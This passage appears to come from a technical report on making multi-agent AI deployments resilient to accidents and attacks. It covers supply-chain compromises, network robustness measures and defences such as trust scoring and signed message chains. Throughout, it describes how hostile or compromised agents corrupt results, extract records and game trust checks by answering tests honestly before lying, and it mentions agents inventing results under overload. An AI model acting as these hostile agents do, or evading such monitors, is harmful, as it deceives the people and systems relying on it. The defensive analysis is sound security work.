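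In the third case, in March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that many agent programs use to connect to different model providers. These versions stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. They were available for only a few hours, but developers and automated systems were downloading LiteLLM around three million times a day. The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing new versions, so the attack spread from the scanner to the library and then to its users.

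These counts measure exposure and can't be compared directly. Many downloads are repeat installations by the same automated systems, and a project that had fixed its version of LiteLLM in advance would not have received the malicious code. A single installation can also expose many people if it runs on a company's shared server. The keys stolen in the LiteLLM attack could also open other systems, including ones that had never installed the library.

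## How should a deployment be assessed for both accidents and attacks?

A deployment needs two numbers, one for accidents and one for attacks, because a single average can look reassuring even when one attack would stop all the work. The number for accidents is the expected loss, which weights the cost of each possible failure by its probability. The number for attacks is the worst-case loss, the most damage an attacker can do within a given budget. A company can work out both in five steps:

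1. Map what depends on what, including the machines and code that components share.
2. Define the service that has to survive.
3. Estimate how often each component fails and how much an attacker can afford to do.
4. Calculate the two losses.
5. Cause failures in the running system and compare the results with the calculation.

### Why one average isn't enough

If component *i* fails on a given day with probability pᵢ and its failure costs Lᵢ, the expected loss per day is roughly

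Σ pᵢLᵢ + Σ qⱼLⱼ.

The second sum covers common causes, where one event *j*, such as a faulty model update, stops many components at once.

For attacks, each component has a price, which is the effort it takes to disable it or take it over. The worst-case loss is

the largest L(S) among all sets S of components whose total price is within the budget.

L(S) is the harm from losing the whole set together, which can be far more than the sum of the harms from losing each member separately. If two servers back each other up, losing either one does no harm, but losing both stops everything that depends on them.

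Suppose a company has 200 workers under four orchestrators, each of which directs 50. All the workers reach their tools through one gateway. Measure the loss by the number of workers that can no longer finish their work, so a worker costs 1, an orchestrator 50 and the gateway 200. If one of these 205 components fails at random, the average loss is

(200 × 1 + 4 × 50 + 1 × 200) / 205 = 600 / 205 ≈ 2.9 workers.

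An attacker who can disable any one component will choose the gateway and stop all 200.

Now suppose the company replaces the gateway with four smaller ones, one for each team. A gateway failure then stops only 50 workers, but any of four gateways can fail. If every component fails with the same small probability *p* each day, the expected loss is 600*p* workers a day both before and after the change. The worst loss from a single component drops from 200 workers to 50. The expected loss does not reflect this improvement because it depends only on how many components each worker needs (itself, its orchestrator and a gateway), not on how many workers share them.

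Real components fail at different rates, which can hide the gateway even further. The rates in this table are invented.

| Cause | Chance per day | Workers stopped | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker crashes | 1% for each of 200 | 1 | 2.0 |
| An orchestrator crashes | 0.5% for each of four | 50 | 1.0 |
| The gateway crashes | 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 |
| A faulty model update stops every agent | 0.2% | 200 | 0.4 |
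| Total | | | 3.6 |

If the company added an attack on the gateway as another row, with an assumed chance of 0.1% a day, the total would rise from 3.6 to 3.8. By that measure, halving the rate of worker crashes would help five times as much as preventing an attack that stops the whole company.

That conclusion would be right for the few companies that care only about the total work lost over many years and know how likely an attack is. Customers notice a day without any workers far more than one missing worker on each of 200 days. The 0.1% is also a guess, and a weak gateway makes an attack on it more likely because attackers can look for weaknesses before choosing a target.

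### Drawing the map

The map should include the message, dependency and placement graphs, along with shared libraries and update sources. It should also show the permissions on each link, because an attacker who takes over a component can use them.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped to write, gives the example of an organisation that lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. A map of the deployment that left out permissions would show the tool as a minor node with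 one link.

A map drawn from design documents will probably be incomplete. The guidance warns that agents can create other agents, that tools can load new software while running, and that tools may act outside what the operator monitors. It recommends keeping a registry of authorised agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. It also refers buyers to American guidance on software bills of materials, which list a product's components. A company should also compare the intended message links with real traffic, because agents can create their own links, as they did on OpenAI's package server.

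### Deciding what has to survive

An assessment needs a standard that can be tested, and "the system stays up" is too vague. The company in the example might require that at least 120 of its 200 workers can finish their work. It would still meet this standard after losing one orchestrator, which leaves 150 workers, but not after losing two. At the rates above, it would fall short about one day a year, nearly always because of the gateway or a model update.

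The number of stopped workers is a poor measure of what an attacker gains from a component that keeps running, so the company needs a second standard for compromise, such as a limit on unauthorised payments or on the number of customer records leaving the system. The worst target may differ between the two standards, as with the support desk's payments server.

### Setting the attacker's budget

Measuring an attacker's budget in days of work is more realistic than counting the components they can disable. Counting is simpler, but it treats a closely guarded gateway as no harder to attack than a worker that reads strangers' emails. For example, an attacker might need one day to disable a worker, 10 days to disable an orchestrator and 25 days to disable the gateway.

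| Budget | Best choice for the attacker | Workers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Five workers | 5 |
| 10 days | One orchestrator | 50 |
| 20 days | Two orchestrators | 100 |
| 25 days | The gateway | 200 |

Nobody knows exactly how many days an attacker has, so a table like this is more useful than a single figure. It also shows where extra protection stops helping. If the company made the gateway four times as hard to attack, an attacker with 40 days could still stop everything by disabling all four orchestrators. The quickest way to push the company below 120 workers is to disable two orchestrators, which takes 20 days however well the company guards the gateway.

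Assessing a deployment for attacks requires two separate judgements about each channel. Li and colleagues distinguish a channel's criticality, the harm that false content would do if it passed through, from its exposure, how easily an attacker can get content into it. In their customer service team, the most damaging channels mostly started at internal agents. Attacks on these channels succeeded about 70% of the time when the team was arranged in a ring, but the attacker first had to compromise an internal agent or intercept its messages. Channels that carried customers' messages or user-editable records were much easier to reach, and attacks on them succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. The editable records were more dangerous than the customers' messages because other agents treated reports from the database as facts but were more sceptical of what customers wrote.

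Prices reflect both criticality and exposure. An assessment based only on criticality would concentrate on channels that few attackers can reach, and one based only on exposure on channels where an attack usually fails. Prices are rough estimates, however, and can change overnight if somebody finds a new flaw.

### Finding the most damaging components

A computer can try every small attack on a deployment with a few hundred components. The 205 components in the example form 20,910 pairs and about 1.4 million groups of three. For bigger networks, or attacks that hit more components at once, an engineer needs a ranking to choose which combinations to test.

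The quickest ranking is by degree. Another is by betweenness, the share of other nodes' shortest paths that run through a node. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed a third ranking called collective influence, which also takes into account how well connected the surrounding nodes are. For a node *i* with kᵢ links, it is

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1),

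where the sum covers every node *j* that is exactly a chosen number of steps away. The method removes the node with the highest score, updates the scores and repeats.

The rankings differ if we replace the gateway with a coordinator that exchanges messages with the four orchestrators. The coordinator has four links, while each orchestrator has 51, one to the coordinator and 50 to its workers. Counting nodes one step away, the coordinator's collective influence is 3 × (4 × 50) = 600. An orchestrator's is only 50 × 3 = 150, because its workers have no other links and so add nothing.

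| Measure | Coordinator | An orchestrator | A worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 4 | 51 | 1 |
| Share of paths between other agents | 75% | 43% | 0% |
| Collective influence | 600 | 150 | 0 |
| Largest connected group after its removal | 51 | 154 | 204 |

Degree puts the orchestrators first, but removing the coordinator breaks the network into much smaller pieces. Betweenness and collective influence both identify it.

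Morone and Makse found large differences between ranking methods in bigger networks. They calculated the smallest share of nodes whose removal should break up a random network. When they chose that many nodes by degree, 50% to 60% of the network stayed connected. Breaking up a network of Twitter users took about 50% more removals with the other rankings they tried than with collective influence. Choosing by degree did worse partly because the hubs were often linked to one another, so removing a second hub from the same cluster did little extra damage.

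Like Newman's formula for epidemics, the theory behind collective influence is exact only for networks with almost no loops, though Morone and Makse expect it to work where loops are not too common. *Collective Influence Algorithm to find influencers via optimal percolation* (Morone, Min and colleagues, 2016) describes two later variants that find slightly smaller sets of critical nodes. These take far too long on a social network of 200 million users, but the extra time would hardly matter for 205 components.

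All three rankings measure connection but not the work that depends on it. If the coordinator only hands out jobs each morning, losing it at noon has no effect until the next day, while losing an orchestrator stops 50 workers at once. Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of importance either. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid may be neither the largest nor the most heavily loaded. Li and colleagues' ranking based on the graph alone did little better than chance at finding the channels where attacks succeeded. Rankings are therefore best used to decide what to test first.

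### One number for a whole sequence of losses

A company that wants to compare two designs may want a measure that covers attacks of every size. Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, proposed the robustness index

R = (1/N) × Σ s(Q), for Q = 1 to N,

where N is the number of nodes and s(Q) is the share of them in the largest connected group after Q removals. The attack always removes the node with the most links, recounting after each removal. R is about 1/N for a star, which falls apart after one loss, and about 0.5 for a network in which every node has a link to every other.

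R also measures damage that the percolation threshold does not. Schneider and colleagues tested this on maps of the European power grid and of Internet service providers. Changing about 5% of the links raised R by 45% for the grid and 55% for the Internet map, but hardly changed the thresholds.

R needs two changes before it suits a deployment of agents. One is to replace the largest connected group with the share of work that still gets done. In the example with one gateway, the attack removes the gateway first, which leaves four separate teams. A quarter of the network is still connected in one group and counts as surviving under R, although no worker can reach a tool.

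| What s(Q) measures | Removal by number of links | Random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Largest connected group | about 0.01 | about 0.37 |
| Workers that can still finish their work | 0 | about 0.25 |

The other change is to stop the sum early. R gives the 150th loss as much weight as the first, but once a company has lost 150 of its 205 components, differences between designs no longer matter to it. If an attacker could remove at most five components, the average should cover only those five removals. Even then, R assumes a fixed order of attack and treats every component as equally hard to remove, so it can't replace the worst-case loss.

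### Breaking things on purpose

The calculated losses depend on the map's accuracy, which the company can check through fault injection, or deliberately stopping components and measuring the effects. If it stops one orchestrator and 80 workers become idle instead of the expected 50, the map is missing some dependencies. Perhaps 30 workers in other teams were waiting for that team's results.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages: simulations, tests in an isolated copy of the system, a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. Each stage exposes the company to more potential harm than the last, so dangerous failures should show up early. They warn that a pilot can be misleading if people supervise it more closely than they will supervise full use, because the supervisors may quietly fix problems between agents. The agents should also be tested with the exact instructions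 and tools they will have in full use, since a small change can alter how the whole group behaves.

Running the system normally and waiting for failures is a poor way to find rare ones. A gateway that fails once in 1,000 days has only about a 9% chance of failing during a 90-day pilot. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in a simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences from real use. If the simulation shows no failures, this estimate is zero whatever the safety factor. It is better to multiply the highest failure rate consistent with the results. After 300 independent runs without a failure, that rate is about 1% (at 95% confidence), so a safety factor of five would give about 5%.

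A success rate can also hide faults. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia and colleagues argue that it can't show whether a team of agents handled a fault or succeeded through a lucky retry. They sort the ways teams recover into four tiers: mechanism, rule, prompt and reasoning. The tiers matter when a company changes models, because a recovery that depends on the model's reasoning may disappear, while one built into the surrounding software probably won't.

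To test a deployment against attacks, a company can hire or appoint a red team, people who try to make the system fail as an attacker would. Reid and colleagues suggest that the red team test the system with a malfunctioning or hostile agent, broken tools, contradictory goals and missing information. They advise keeping the team independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet and little reason to welcome bad news.

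The red team should know the defences. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a defence protected the two channels that their method ranked as most critical, and the attacker could corrupt three. An attacker who targeted the three highest-ranked channels succeeded 9% of the time, while one who knew which two were protected and avoided them succeeded 58% of the time. A company that tested only against the first attacker would have badly overestimated its safety.

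Some tests should combine an accident with an attack. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes how one could lead to the other. In its example, a small flaw makes agents keep replanning and passing tasks around until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept. In the confusion, one agent picks a malicious tool, which compromises another agent and gains access to sensitive data. Testing the overload and the malicious tool separately could miss this, because each might be harmless alone. The guidance recommends chaos testing, the deliberate disruption of a system to see how it copes, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, engineers map which parts of a system control which others, then look for places where a command given at the wrong time, or not given at all, would be dangerous.

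### When no company can see the whole map

A company can list its own suppliers, but it usually can't see what those suppliers depend on. A model provider knows its customers but not which other services they use. Outside researchers can't find these dependencies by scanning tool servers, because login checks keep them out. Two companies may therefore share a critical component without knowing it.

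Most guidance on agents doesn't solve this problem. Reid and colleagues deal only with agents that one organisation controls, and leave out hostile settings. They also concentrate on how likely failures are rather than how much harm they do, so their methods help to estimate only the probabilities in the expected loss. The 2026 guidance covers attacks and outside suppliers, and advises organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. But it sets no limit on how many agents may depend on one component and gives no method for adding up the risks. It also describes methods for testing the security of agents as immature, and recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks.

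Like Stein, Hammond and colleagues warn about many agents relying on the same few models. They recommend monitoring whole networks of AI systems, including how often the systems interact, whether they form clusters and how central particular systems are. That would require data from many companies, most of which have no reason to publish it.

Financial regulators in the European Union have a way to get such data. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their contracts for computing and communications services. Supervisors combine the registers and can then see which suppliers many firms share. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out how they decide which suppliers are critical. A supplier has to pass three numerical tests before a closer examination:

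- **Reach:** in at least one category of firm, such as banks, it supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms, and those firms hold 10% or more of the category's assets.
- **Important customers:** its users include firms whose failure could endanger the financial system.
- **Difficulty of replacement:** at least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it very hard to move.

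The supervisors then consider how much harm an interruption would cause, whether the affected firms depend on each other, and whether suppliers share subcontractors. They published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). It has 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). Supervisors now examine how these companies manage their risks.

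These tests measure how much would depend on a supplier, regardless of how likely it is to fail, so they are closer to the worst-case loss than to the expected loss and usefully complement Reid and colleagues' methods. It is also valuable to consider how hard a supplier is to replace, as well as counting its links, because a supplier with many customers does less harm if they can leave quickly.

The same approach would find large model providers and hosts more easily than the small components that attackers have used. The registers list contracts, and there is usually no contract for a free library such as LiteLLM. Trivy, the security scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM, would be even harder to spot, because most of those at risk never used it directly. The 10% test can also miss a supplier that serves 9% of the firms in every category. The supervisors may work from data up to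 a year old, while tool servers can change hosts or disappear within weeks.

Outside finance, a company has to ask its suppliers which hosts and subcontractors could interrupt their service by failing. For example, two model providers that it uses as backups for each other might depend on the same computing centre. If the providers won't say where their models run, the company should include a shared failure in its expected loss and assume that a well-informed attacker may know about any centre they share.

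## Which designs protect against both, and at what cost?

No design that researchers have studied protects fully against both accidents and attacks. Spare components are the usual protection against accidents, but they do little against an attacker who takes over a component, and can even help the attacker. Splitting a deployment into separate parts limits what an attacker can reach, but the deployment still loses just as much work to accidents on average. A company can combine the two approaches if it accepts the extra machines, model calls and upkeep.

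### A second gateway

The deployment with 200 workers, four orchestrators and one gateway stops completely when the gateway fails. If the company adds a second gateway on a different machine, and either one can carry all the traffic, losing one gateway stops no workers. The most workers that a single component's failure can stop then falls from 200 to the 50 under one orchestrator. This design requires twice the gateway capacity, half of which is idle on a normal day. With less capacity, the surviving gateway could fail from overload.

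If both gateways run on the same machine, a failure of that machine stops all 200 workers again. Any other part the gateways share, such as a settings file, can have the same effect.

A second gateway also gives an attacker another way in. An attacker has to disable both gateways to stop all the workers through them, but can steal the keys that the gateways use to reach the tools by taking over just one. If each gateway has an independent 5% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that an attacker takes over at least one is 9.75%. An attacker who controls one gateway can then crash the healthy one, and the system will automatically send all 200 workers to the compromised gateway.

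The table compares five arrangements. As before, *p* is the small probability that any one component fails on a given day. In the third row, *p* also applies to the shared machine.

| Gateways | Worst loss from one failure | Expected loss per day | Workers an attacker can reach through one gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 600*p* | 200 |
| Two, on separate machines | 50 | about 400*p* | up to 200 |
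| Two, on the same machine | 200 | about 600*p* | up to 200 |
| Four, one per team | 50 | 600*p* | 50 |
| Eight, two per team on separate machines | 50 | about 400*p* | 50 |

The last arrangement does best in every column. It needs no more capacity than two full-size gateways, because each of the eight serves only 50 workers. But the company has to update and monitor eight gateways instead of two. The 50 in the last column is also correct only if each team's gateways have keys for that team alone.

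At the failure rates invented earlier, a second gateway would prevent about a third of the days on which fewer than 120 workers can finish their work. Most of the remaining bad days come from faulty model updates, which stop every agent no matter how many gateways there are.

### Moving links instead of adding them

Protecting a network against attack can require many more links. In *Optimization of Robustness of Complex Networks*, Paul, Tanizawa and colleagues give the example of a star with seven nodes and six links, which splits into isolated nodes if it loses its centre. Joining the six outer nodes in a ring keeps the network connected after the loss of any one node, but doubles the number of links.

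*2-Peak and 3-Peak Optimal Complex Networks* (Valente, Sarkar and Stone, 2004) proves that, for a fixed number of links, the best network never needs more than three different degrees (numbers of links per node), whether it has to withstand failures, attacks or both. Resistance to random failure is greatest when degrees vary most, which happens when every node has either the fewest links allowed or the most. An attacker removes the best-connected nodes first, so any extra links on those nodes are wasted and it's better to cap their degree at a moderate level. A network that has to withstand both may therefore need nodes of low, moderate and high degree. The power grid of the western United States and the Internet's routers both fall short of the best design with the same number of links.

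Paul and colleagues looked for the network with the largest sum of its thresholds for random failure and attack. Their best network of N nodes has one hub, with a number of links proportional to N^(2/3), and all the other nodes have the same number of links as each other. For 10,000 nodes with an average of three links, their formulas give the hub about 1,130 links. The threshold is about 98% for random failure and 45% for attack, compared with 50% for both if every node had exactly three links.

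The 98% is misleading because Paul and colleagues treat the chance of losing the hub as close to zero, which is reasonable only when few nodes fail. Once a little under half the nodes have failed, the ordinary nodes need the hub to stay connected. If 90% of the nodes fail at random, there is a 90% chance that the hub is one of them. The support desk's single orchestrator had the same problem.

Both studies also consider failures and attacks separately. *Optimization of Network Robustness to Waves of Targeted and Random Attacks* considers failures and attacks that hit the same network in turn, and again argues for a network in which each node has one of two degrees. But once attackers have removed all the hubs, random losses can easily break up what is left.

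### Onion networks

Schneider and colleagues made networks more robust without changing any node's degree. They picked two links at random, swapped their ends, and kept the change if it raised the robustness index R. Changing two links in the European power grid raised R by 15%.

The artificial networks improved in this way came to resemble an onion, with the best-connected nodes in a core and rings of less and less connected nodes around it. Nearly any two nodes with the same degree can reach each other without passing through a better-connected node, so the outer rings stay connected when an attacker removes the core. The shortest paths between nodes become slightly longer.

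Onion networks withstand random losses too. Wu and Holme (2011), in *Onion structure and network robustness*, built them directly by making links more likely between nodes of similar degree. Their networks resisted attack almost as well as ones improved by swapping links. In a separate test with 2,000 nodes, a connected core survived until nearly all the nodes had failed at random. According to the review *Structure and dynamics of core-periphery networks* (2013), a later mathematical analysis by Tanizawa and others confirmed that this structure is close to the best possible against both threats.

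That result covers only the loss of nodes in a single network. Zeng and Liu (2012), in *Enhancing network robustness for malicious attacks*, found that a network made to resist the loss of nodes may not resist the loss of links. The best structure against lost links looked entirely different. In preliminary simulations by Wu and Holme, onion networks also became more fragile to both failures and attacks when their nodes depended on each other to function.

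Agents depend on each other in this way, so an onion layout is less useful for them than for a power grid. It would link orchestrators to orchestrators and workers to workers. That helps if a spare orchestrator can take over a lost one's team, but a link between two refund workers doesn't replace a lost payments server. The new links can also carry harmful content. Swapping links leaves kappa unchanged, so by Newman's formula a compromise spreads as easily as before, but direct links between hubs probably help it spread more easily.

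### Teams that can tolerate liars

Extra links protect against a lying agent only if the honest agents can ignore some of what they hear. But if each agent ignores up to F neighbours and the network has too few links, the team can split into groups that no longer listen to each other. Researchers in distributed computing prevent this with a property called *r*-robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbours outside that group. If *r* is F + 1, that agent still listens to at least one outsider after ignoring F neighbours.

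A star is only 1-robust because two workers, treated as two groups of one, each have a single outside neighbour, the orchestrator. A worker that ignores the orchestrator receives no messages, so F must be zero. A fully connected team of seven is 4-robust, which allows F = 3.

A large team doesn't need to be fully connected. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* describes how to build a 4-robust network by fully connecting seven agents and linking every other agent to any four of them. For 101 agents this takes 397 links, compared with 100 for a star and 5,050 for a fully connected team. The seven central agents would have about 60 links each, so the network still has hubs. The protection also requires that no reliable agent has more than three bad neighbours. An attacker who takes over four of the seven central agents breaks that condition while controlling 4% of the team.

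The same study tested a method for deciding which neighbours to ignore. Each agent answers a question and scores its answer between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. It then scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of those that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. An older method, from Zheng and colleagues' work on malicious agents in star networks, lets agents report their own confidence, so a liar can claim to be certain.

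In the hardest test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three hostile ones answered problems from a mathematics competition. Each honest agent was right on every problem before the discussion began. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of the problems with the new method and 10.0% with the older one. The new method prevented most of the harm from the hostile agents, but the honest agents would have done better without any discussion. Weaker agents had more to gain from discussion. On another set of mathematics problems, where only one of the seven agents was hostile, two honest agents running on a small model improved from about 43% to 55–60%.

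A team of *n* agents that discusses a question for T rounds makes

n(1 + 2T)

calls to a language model. Seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, while a simple vote among seven agents needs seven. At the size of the support desk, six rounds would take 1,313 calls for each question.

The hostile agents were also easy to catch because they repeated a weak model's answers to unrelated questions. An attacker that writes plausible wrong answers would be harder to filter out. The mathematical guarantee offers little protection against such an attacker. It ensures that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable answer, but a convincing wrong answer can score that high too. The experiments included only teams of seven or nine agents, and only questions with answers that could be checked.

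### Learning whom to trust

If agents can learn which neighbours are reliable, they can give a liar less weight without ignoring it completely. Abedini and colleagues tested this by having the system's owner ask the agents questions with known answers, give each agent a trust score based on its accuracy, and tell the others to rely mostly on the agents with high scores.

In one version, the owner sets the scores after ten test questions and never changes them. This worked well against an attacker that lied from the start, but an attacker that answered the test questions correctly and lied afterwards succeeded much more often than with no defence. Another version adds random checks, which update the scores on about a fifth of the later questions. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the three attacker positions (centre of a star, edge of a star and fully connected team).

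| Model | No defence | Fixed scores, attacker always lies | Fixed scores, attacker earns trust first | Random checks added, attacker earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

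Even with random checks, three of the five models did worse against the patient attacker than with no defence. The patient attacker is a worst case, because it knows which questions are the test. But a compromised agent that was honest for months would have earned its good score in the same way, without knowing about any test.

Abedini and colleagues also tested two simpler protections. Making the honest agents more stubborn and persuasive usually helped, but stubborn agents find it harder to agree. Enlarging the team from four agents to eight also generally helped, though it helped least when the attacker was at the centre of a star network. Each added agent also requires more model calls.

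A trust score can protect even a team in which most agents are hostile. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested teams with two honest agents and three hostile ones, all running on small models. After each question, the system raised or lowered each agent's score according to the quality of the team's answer and that agent's contribution to it. On school mathematics problems, using the scores raised accuracy from 23% to 43% with one model and from 65% to 75.5% with another. But on one set of research questions, a third model did seven percentage points worse with the scores.

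Both defences need a central part that the attacker can't control. In Abedini and colleagues' design, the owner sets all the trust scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues use one language model to judge the answers and, in most of their tests, another to combine them. Anyone who took over the part that sets the scores could make the whole team trust a lying agent. That part is a new hub, although a company may find it easier to guard than an orchestrator because it does less.

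### Removing the centre

A team can also work without an orchestrator. Each agent does the part of a task it can, then chooses another agent to continue. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four that worked this way. Each agent held only some of the facts needed for a task, and the experimenters made one randomly chosen agent malicious.

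When the agents ran on gpt-6.1-sol, 63% to 74% of the tasks passed through the malicious agent, depending on the attack. In a team of four with an orchestrator, a randomly chosen agent would be the orchestrator only 25% of the time. Removing the orchestrator left no single best target, but it made a random compromise much more dangerous.

An agent on the path could do almost anything an orchestrator could:

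- By giving the user a false answer, or by rewriting the task, it made the result wrong every time.
- By corrupting an intermediate result, it made the final answer wrong 46% of the time.
- By padding the task with useless text, it made the team process 7.7 times as much input.
- By asking another agent about its past work, it obtained 94% of the relevant records.

The attack affected a large share of tasks partly because the team had only four agents. Without an attacker, a task took about three steps, so most of the agents had a turn. If a task took three steps in a team of 100 and the work was spread evenly, one bad agent would take part in only about 3% of tasks. It could raise that share by exaggerating its abilities, much as the agent in *The Show-Up Attack* drew extra work.

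Without an orchestrator, nobody sees the whole task, so it's hard to find out which agent caused a bad result. Laws and colleagues had each agent sign its messages and include a digital fingerprint of the previous message, so that later changing or removing a message would break the chain of fingerprints. The signatures and fingerprints added almost nothing to the running time. A language model then read the record to identify the agent responsible. Together, the signatures and the model identified the malicious agent in 98% of attacks on average, though for four of the 13 kinds of attack they could only narrow the blame to two agents.

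The checks caught those four kinds while the task was running, but the model examined the others only afterwards, when a refund would already have been paid. The experimenters also told the model that an attack had happened, so the 98% doesn't show how often it would detect an attack unprompted, or how often it would flag an honest agent when nothing was wrong. The method also assumes that malicious agents don't work together. It needs a trusted auditor and a shared directory of the agents' signing keys, so the team still depends on central components even without an orchestrator.

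### Guarding the centre

A central service can enforce a security rule for everyone who uses it. Smithery, which hosts tool servers, checks logins at a central gateway, so developers who use it don't have to set up the check themselves. Sohail found that 53 of the 56 reachable servers hosted by Smithery required a login, and none let a stranger list its tools. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open. This doesn't prove that the platform caused the difference, because careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery.

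The same check keeps out researchers and companies that want to look for malicious tool descriptions before connecting their agents. In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 reachable servers (83%) were closed to outside scanning. The scanner could examine only seven servers and rated all of them safe, but very little can be inferred from that about the rest. The 83% depends heavily on Smithery's large share of the sample. The figure was 50% among servers hosted elsewhere.

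Sohail suggests a public log of tool descriptions that allows additions but no deletions. Anyone could read a description there without logging in to the server, and an agent's software could check that the server's description matches the logged one. These checks would reveal a malicious description or an unannounced change to one. The log could easily miss a case like postmark-mcp, which began copying emails to an outside address, because a server can change what it does without changing its tool descriptions.

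Putting many servers behind one guard also makes the guard a valuable target, as the flaw in Smithery's build system showed.

### One strong hub or several weak ones?

Suppose the company can guard one gateway well enough to keep the yearly chance of a takeover at 2%. If it spreads the same effort over four gateways, one per team, each has a 5% chance of being taken over. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that takeovers are independent and that a takeover stops every worker behind the gateway.

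| | One strong gateway | Four weaker gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one takeover in a year | 2% | 18.5% |
| Workers affected per year, on average | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of falling below 120 workers | 2% | 1.4% |

The four gateways are worse on average but slightly less likely to cause a disaster. They could lose that advantage because they would probably run the same program and share its flaws. If a shared flaw accounted for a third of the risk to each gateway, the chance of falling below 120 workers would be about 2.3%, higher than with one strong gateway.

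A company that can't make its gateways truly separate is therefore better off with fewer, better-protected ones. Separate machines and keys are fairly cheap. Separately written programs cost much more, and even those often failed on the same inputs in the missile-interceptor experiment. Concentrating protection on hubs can also greatly reduce the effort needed to stop a compromise from spreading, as in the 10,000-node example.

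The case for splitting is stronger when a hub controls something valuable. At the support desk, the payments server could hold every refund above a set amount until a person approves it. That would limit the damage if the orchestrator made mistakes or an attacker took control of it. The approvals would take staff time and delay refunds. The server would also need a daily limit on total refunds, since an attacker could otherwise take the same money in many small ones.
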